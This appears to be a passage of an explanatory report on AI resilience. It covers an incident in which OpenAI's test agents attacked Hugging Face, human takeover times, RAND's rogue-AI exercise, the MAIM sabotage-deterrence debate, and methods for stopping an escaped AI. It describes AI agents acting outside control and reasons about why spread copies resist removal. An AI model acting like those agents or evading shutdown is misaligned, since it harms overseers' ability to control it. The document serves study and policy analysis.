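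Hugging Face responded faster, partly because it used AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorting through security data helped raise the alarm, and that AI agents analysed the attack log in hours, when people would usually have taken days. Even so, the attackers had access over a weekend. They entered production on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its alerts had worked less well at weekends.

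The defenders at Hugging Face also lost time because commercial AI services' safety filters blocked the real attack commands they had to submit for analysis. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on their own machines. A defender whose only AI runs in somebody else's data centre could face a similar delay if an attack disabled that data centre.

The July attack did not stop anyone's AI from working. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had altered the public models it distributes, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products. But a saboteur would have had the same weekend to alter models.

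### Taking over from a machine

A person in a partly automated car has only seconds to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond to the car's request to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. The median was about four and a half seconds when they had nothing else to do, and about six when they had been reading.

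At 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second, a car travels 85 metres in 2.7 seconds, nearly 190 metres in six, and 800 metres in the slowest driver's 25.7. Braking hard to a stop takes roughly another 70 metres. The long times come from drivers who knew they could take as long as they liked, and most people respond faster in an emergency. But after touching the wheel, a driver who has been reading still has to find out what the other cars are doing before they are fully in control.

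These experiments also cover only cases in which the car signals that it needs help. If an attacker has damaged the weights of the car's neural network, the car may keep going in the wrong direction without warning, and the driver has to notice the mistake. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The car was travelling at around 20 metres a second. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that its sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that the driver looked back at the road about one second before it.

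Skill can fade as well as attention. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. Their hands-on flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If other jobs are similar, people who supervise AI may lose the habit of planning a task while still being able to carry out each step.

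For some machines, human rescue is impossible. A drone that loses its flight computer 100 metres up hits the ground in about four and a half seconds, and a remote pilot usually can't steer it without that computer.

### Choosing a response before knowing who did it

Governments have more time than drivers, but they may need to know who is attacking before they can decide what to do. RAND, an American research institute, explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

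In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learnt that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

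The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they preferred an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close technical cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the response needed a week later.

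Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the country could shut down all such machines at once, and wanted to know which ones it could switch off individually. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action, even if it caused disruption.

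RAND wrote the one-week delay into the story, so the exercise is poor evidence of how long a real government would take. It is good evidence of what such a group would argue about, although RAND chose a scenario that emphasised loss of control over AI, and its own analysts decided which parts of the discussion mattered. Across the four runs, current or former government officials and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and one run had only one such participant among 12. The delay was realistic, though. In July 2026, a week passed between Hugging Face cutting off the attackers and OpenAI recognising them as its own agents, even though OpenAI had the agents' records on its own computers.

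An operator can sometimes act before finding the culprit. If a shutdown costs $C$, an attack that continues costs $H$, and the probability that the alarm is genuine is $p$, a shutdown is worthwhile when

$$pH > C$$

If stopping a service costs $1 million and an unchecked attack would cost $50 million, the operator should stop the service whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. An alarm that was right once in 25 times (4%) would be worth acting on, but the person on duty would remember the 24 pointless shutdowns and the complaints that followed. OpenAI now plans to specify in advance which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to pause or end a test.

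### Can software respond instead?

Computers already respond to most failures without human help. In a chatbot service, the router checks that each replica responds and redirects requests from any that don't, which is called failover. If it checks every five seconds and drops a replica after three missed responses, users wait about 15 seconds before their requests go to another replica. Failover handles crashed machines well, but it misses a replica with damaged weights because that replica still responds promptly. To catch damaged weights, the operator has to connect failover to canary inputs or a hash check.

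A training run recovers from its last checkpoint. Saving often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save stops the run for $C$ minutes, the run saves every $\tau$ minutes, and failures come every $M$ minutes on average. A typical failure strikes halfway between saves and destroys $\tau/2$ minutes of work. The share of time lost is therefore about

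$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The best interval, known as Young's approximation after a 1974 paper by John Young, is

$$\tau = \sqrt{2CM}$$

and it brings the loss down to $\sqrt{2C/M}$, half of it from saving and half from repeated work.

| Average time between failures | 2-minute saves: interval and loss | 10-second saves: interval and loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 27 minutes, 15% | 7.7 minutes, 4% |
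| 1 hour | 15 minutes, 26% | 4.5 minutes, 7% |
| 20 minutes | 9 minutes, 45% | 2.6 minutes, 13% |

If a run takes two minutes to save, an attacker who could cause a failure every 20 minutes would waste nearly half of its time without destroying anything. Forced resets like those in GPUThor, which came about once an hour on one workstation card, would waste about a quarter if every GPU had to wait for the one that failed. The operator's best response is to save faster, since ten-second saves would cut the loss by more than two-thirds. These estimates use an approximation that works best when failures are rare and leaves out restart time. A fuller calculation with two-minute saves, a failure every 20 minutes and ten-minute restarts gives useful work for little more than a third of the time.

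Checkpoints are less help if nobody notices the damage for weeks. An operator who saved every 27 minutes and kept everything for 14 days, the median time to discover an intruder, would have about 750 copies. At a terabyte each, they would be expensive to store and still wouldn't go back far enough for half of all intrusions. Keeping every checkpoint for one day and one a day for six months would take about 230 terabytes and go back much further. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now routinely go after backups, so at least some copies have to be out of an intruder's reach.

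Security companies recommend AI for the response as well. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that half of the organisations with breaches had used AI agents to find intruders, respond and contain the damage, and that AI and automation saved an average of $1.93 million per breach. This comparison comes from a seller of such tools, and companies that can afford them may also have better staff and newer computers, which would reduce their losses anyway.

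OpenAI similarly claims that in July the automatic safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched them off for the test to measure what the models could do. METR did not check the claim.

### When the attacker wants a shutdown

Automatic shutdowns create a new risk because an attacker can trigger them deliberately. Suppose a service has ten replicas, each running at 85% of capacity, and software removes any replica whose weights fail a hash check. An attacker changes one bit in each of two replicas. The changes are harmless and no user would notice them, but the software removes both replicas. The remaining eight would then have to run at 106% of capacity to handle the same load, so they respond late. The router treats the delay as a fault and removes another replica, which increases the load on the rest until the service stops.

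In San Francisco in 2023, activists used this kind of weakness against driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped and stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. This was easy to exploit because stopping was the safe response to an obstructed sensor.

Designers can make a system slower to react so that it ignores false alarms, but the delay is dangerous when the threat is real. Uber's software detected 1.2 seconds before the crash in Tempe that a collision was imminent, but it waited a second before acting because Uber had added a pause to prevent unnecessary braking.

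Automatic systems can also set one another off. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable when a system is both complex and tightly linked. Such a system has so little slack that an error may spread before people can even understand it. The disconnections on PJM's grid in July 2026 followed this pattern, with the first ones setting off more.

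One compromise is to let software take small, reversible steps and leave large ones to people. For example, software might pause one server immediately but need a person's approval to remove more than a tenth of the replicas. This limit would have prevented the chain of shutdowns at the ten-replica service. But if an attacker really had damaged half the replicas, it would keep most of the bad ones in use until a person approved their removal. The right limit depends on what the service does. A service that suggests recipes can give some strange answers for ten minutes, but one that calculates drug doses should probably stop.

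### Working by hand

If both the AI and its automatic replacement fail, people have to do the work themselves. Ukraine's electricity companies managed this in December 2015, when hackers remotely switched off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies still had switches that worked without a computer, and staff who knew how to use them. They ran parts of the network manually long afterwards.

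Many computers can't be repaired remotely once they won't start. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Technicians had to restart many of them one at a time, which took days. The crashes were accidental, but they show that people can take much longer to repair damage than an automatic system takes to spread it.

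Having enough people is often the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a chatbot handles 6,000 customer enquiries an hour, and a person needs ten minutes for each. Replacing the chatbot would take 1,000 people on every shift. A company that dismissed those people when it introduced the chatbot can't hire and train replacements in a few hours. It could plan to handle only the most urgent tenth of enquiries, but it would still need 100 trained people on every shift and a way to identify the urgent enquiries without the AI.

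Those people also need information in a form they can use. A doctor can read a scan without AI only if the image reaches them without passing through the failed service. Printed instructions, telephone numbers and a list of who may take which decision cost little, but somebody has to keep them up to date. Practice costs more, because staff have to switch the AI off from time to time and work more slowly. Hospitals and airlines already train for the loss of their computers, but a company that bought AI to save labour has an obvious reason to skip such training.

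## Could a state or a society reliably disable an AI on purpose?

People might want to disable an AI because a rival state is building it or because nobody controls it any longer. Some strategists think states could deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage it, which assumes that sabotage is fairly easy. A RAND researcher has examined ways to stop an AI that has already spread around the world and doubts that any would work.

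### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had one might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten other states, they argue, those states would sabotage any project to build one before it was finished, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

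The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack one another because the victim could still strike back. Under MAIM, by contrast, the rival acts first. MAIM depends on three premises: rivals can see that a project is getting close, sabotage can stop it, and the state running the project believes that rivals will act.

A rival would start with the least violent methods.

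| Step | What the rival does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project, and may steal its methods or weights | Spies often stay in company networks for months |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils a training run | Fast16 falsified engineering simulations, but nobody has publicly tested the idea on a large training run |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre, for example through its cooling | No well-documented case at an AI data centre |
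| Physical attack | Destroys the site | Drones and missiles damaged data centres in 2026, during wars |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

### Would rivals see the decisive moment?

Spies and satellites can count buildings and estimate their power use. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these measures are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less hardware than leading American ones, and senior US officials said they were surprised. At least a dozen American companies are developing leading models, some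 at several sites. A breakthrough at any of these sites could come too fast for a rival to understand it in time, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

A rival might therefore miss the decisive moment, or it might mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance and attack for nothing. False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a state is close to superintelligence, and that its rival's spies would raise the alarm in 80% of such years but also in 10% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

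$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

so about seven alarms in ten would be false. Arnold fears that states would act on them anyway, because each would expect the other to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But knowing that a race is dangerous doesn't help a government decide whether a particular alarm justifies an attack.

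Hendrycks and Khoja do suggest a line that no state should cross, which they call an intelligence recursion. In a recursion, AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, with many of them designing the next generation. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

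An intelligence recursion is a more definite line than superintelligence, but a project could approach it gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this "salami slicing", because no single step looks worth a war. If AI did 60% of a company's research one year and 80% the next, a rival would struggle to say when the danger became intolerable. Inspections of data centres would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think states would accept them to avoid sabotage, but the inspectors would still have to be able to recognise a recursion.

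### Would sabotage do more than delay?

A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney expect both, and say that states might also spread future projects over many sites or hide them underground. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

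Dispersal makes a large difference. Suppose a state divides a six-month training run equally among ten sites, and a rival destroys three of them halfway through. The remaining seven sites would need

$$3 \times \frac{10}{7} \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

to do the last three months' work, so the attack would cause a delay of about 1.3 months. This assumes that the software can redistribute the work and that slow connections between the sites don't hold it up. If the whole run had been at one site, it would have stopped until its owner found other machines.

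Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotage would be effective for now. Leading AI projects use very large data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on its models. The argument about chips is the strongest, as Yandex's difficulty in replacing GPUs under sanctions suggests.

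The argument about lax security may not hold for long. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites designed to protect AI models from the most capable states. These sites keep parts of the system strictly isolated from one another, use one-way data links, and run software whose behaviour engineers have checked with mathematical proofs. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology. They are meant for running finished models, not for training new ones, and their protections wouldn't stop a missile. If training sites became equally hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with physical attacks, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

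### Would anyone believe the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, pointed out that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It might as well carry on and hope. Let $G$ be what the state gains if it succeeds, $q$ the probability that sabotage stops it, and $M$ the additional cost of being sabotaged compared with giving up voluntarily. The threat deters the state only if

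$$qM > (1-q)G$$

If $M$ is zero, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, $M$ must be more than a quarter of $G$ for the threat to work. A state that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant world power would probably value that far above four times the cost of a few data centres. The threat would have more force if the state also feared a wider war, or feared losing control of its own AI, which would make $G$ smaller.

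The rival has reasons to hesitate too. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case the United States could ignore their threats. If either side attacked, the other might retaliate. Mazarr warns that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and might go to war over a misunderstanding.

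Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know it was hostile. This claim is weaker than saying no state would dare to begin, although they still believe few would continue once they expected such a response.

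Fortifying a data centre is also an unreliable sign of hostility. After the strikes of 2026, any company with a data centre near a war has good reason to want thick walls and air defences. A rival that treated these defences as preparations for world domination could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Mazarr would encourage countries to protect their data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that no single step gives one country control of the rest. His alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines a mutual promise not to attack AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment, and dispersed and well-defended data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends more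 resilient AI infrastructure, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Both proposals look safer than MAIM if progress is gradual. If one country could leap far ahead in a few months, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, and resilient data centres would protect the country making the leap.

### Evidence from the Gulf and Russia

The 2026 strikes support the premise that data centres are vulnerable. Neither Iran nor Ukraine has the resources of a superpower, yet several large sites have gone out of service for months. If the unconfirmed reports about Yandex are correct, drones also stopped all three of its working supercomputers in less than a week.

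But those supercomputers were tiny compared with what a bid for superintelligence would need. The attackers were also already at war, so we can't infer from their strikes whether a similar attack in peacetime would start a war. They only had to find the buildings and didn't need to know how far any AI project had advanced, so the strikes provide almost no evidence about whether rivals could recognise the decisive moment.

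The strikes also did not test deterrence, since nobody is known to have told Amazon or Yandex to stop developing AI or face attack. Even after the strikes in Russia, outsiders disagreed about whether Ukraine had been aiming at AI, and an attack meant as a warning has to be much clearer than that. The UAE reportedly responded by considering air defences and underground buildings while construction of its AI campus continued. A government that did this under MAIM would be doing what Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid.

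In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Less than six months later, Iran responded to further US and Israeli attacks by striking Amazon's data centres. One war isn't enough evidence to judge whether pre-emption works, but this one makes pre-emption look less stabilising than they suggested.

### Stopping an AI that is already everywhere

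MAIM is meant to stop an AI before it is finished. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI had escaped human control, was spreading around the world and threatened large numbers of people. He looks only at methods that might work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help. He leaves out bombing data centres because he doubts that anyone could do it on a global scale.

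**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage the electronics that the AI runs on. To produce the strongest pulse, the explosion has to be less than about 100 km up, and Vermeer estimates that it would then reach more than three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 km². The Earth has about 150 million km² of land, so covering a fraction $f$ of it would take

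$$N = \frac{150{,}000{,}000\,f}{100{,}000} = 1{,}500f$$

explosions, or 150 for a tenth of the land. There would also have to be pauses between them, because each explosion ionises the air in which the next pulse has to form.

The computers might survive the pulse, since a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to about a tenth of its strength. Some might still crash, but Vermeer is considering an AI that no longer needs people to maintain its hardware, so the AI might restart them itself. He thinks only an actual attack could show how much damage the pulse would do.

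The harm to people is easier to predict. They would lose electricity and communications over huge areas, which would take away much of their ability to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the launch for an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer would consider a pulse only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity, but an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did. If people knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

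**Internet shutdown.** An AI that copies itself from one computer to another needs a connection between them. Vermeer describes three ways to break the connections:

- Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies withdrew all these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and the government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment.
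- The domain name system turns a name such as a website's into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the servers at its root, nine of them based in the United States, so this option is more practical. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. However, an AI could simply use the numerical addresses, which people find hard to remember and computers do not.
- Workers could disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet, over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many private links and satellites besides. Cutting the busiest routes would slow traffic a great deal without stopping it.

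Any of these might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating, but it would still run on the computers it had already reached. People would have to remove it from each one without using the internet to organise the work. Meanwhile, they would have trouble with payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power stations and waterworks. A long shutdown could kill people even if the AI did nothing more.

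**Specialised AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would spread from computer to computer, as the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would use up processing power, leaving little for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI was defending.

A hunter/killer would probably need a lot of independence to beat such an opponent, and people might then lose control of it too. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter/killer's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, an important advantage over a rogue AI that might have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, although nobody has built such a program. Even if the vermin worked as intended, they could do serious harm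 by competing with hospitals and power companies for computers.

Vermeer suggests using a specialised hunter/killer AI first, then an internet shutdown, with the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the hunter/killer can't follow its target across a broken network, and a pulse might destroy the data centres the hunter/killer runs on. He concludes that none of the methods is reliable and that people should concentrate on preventing situations that would require them.

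### One site and many copies

MAIM's supporters think AI is fragile and Vermeer fears that it is not, but they are discussing AI at different stages. A training run at one site stops if any essential part fails. If it depends on $k$ parts and an attacker can break each with probability $q$, the chance of stopping it is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If an AI needs all 20 of its parts to run, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of breaking each one, the attacker has about a 99% chance of stopping the AI. Earlier failures of training runs show that the stop may be brief, but the attacker can try again or destroy the site.

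To eliminate a finished model, an attacker has to destroy every copy. With $n$ independent copies, the chance of success is

$$q^n$$

If there are 1,000 copies of an AI and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about one in 23,000. Making another copy can take only minutes.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the copies share a weakness, such as a flaw in the software that runs them. One program could then use that weakness to delete many copies, which may be why such a hunter/killer program looks more promising than attacking buildings one by one.

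Having many copies doesn't by itself make an AI hard to stop. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, but the companies that operate them can switch those copies off. Nobody has that power over an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, or over an AI that has copied itself onto stolen machines.

A copy on a disk also does nothing until a computer runs it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the limits of computation and physics. Cutting the power to large data centres could leave a rogue AI with only a few slow copies on smaller machines. That would not get rid of it, but might keep it from doing much harm while people looked for those copies. A smaller model that ran well on ordinary computers would be much harder to contain.

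Sabotage is therefore most likely to succeed while the weights are still at one site, and MAIM could shorten that period. A spy who steals the weights creates another copy, and a developer who expects a missile strike has good reason to keep backups in several countries. If the model later turned out to be dangerous, anyone trying to disable it would have to find every copy.

Governments would have a better chance if they prepared in advance. Vermeer notes that countries which had already agreed on a plan could act locally and together, rather than rely on one country taking drastic action that affects the whole world. Smith and colleagues also found in their exercise that advance planning was important. A plan could specify who may order a data centre to shut down and who holds the other copies of its models.
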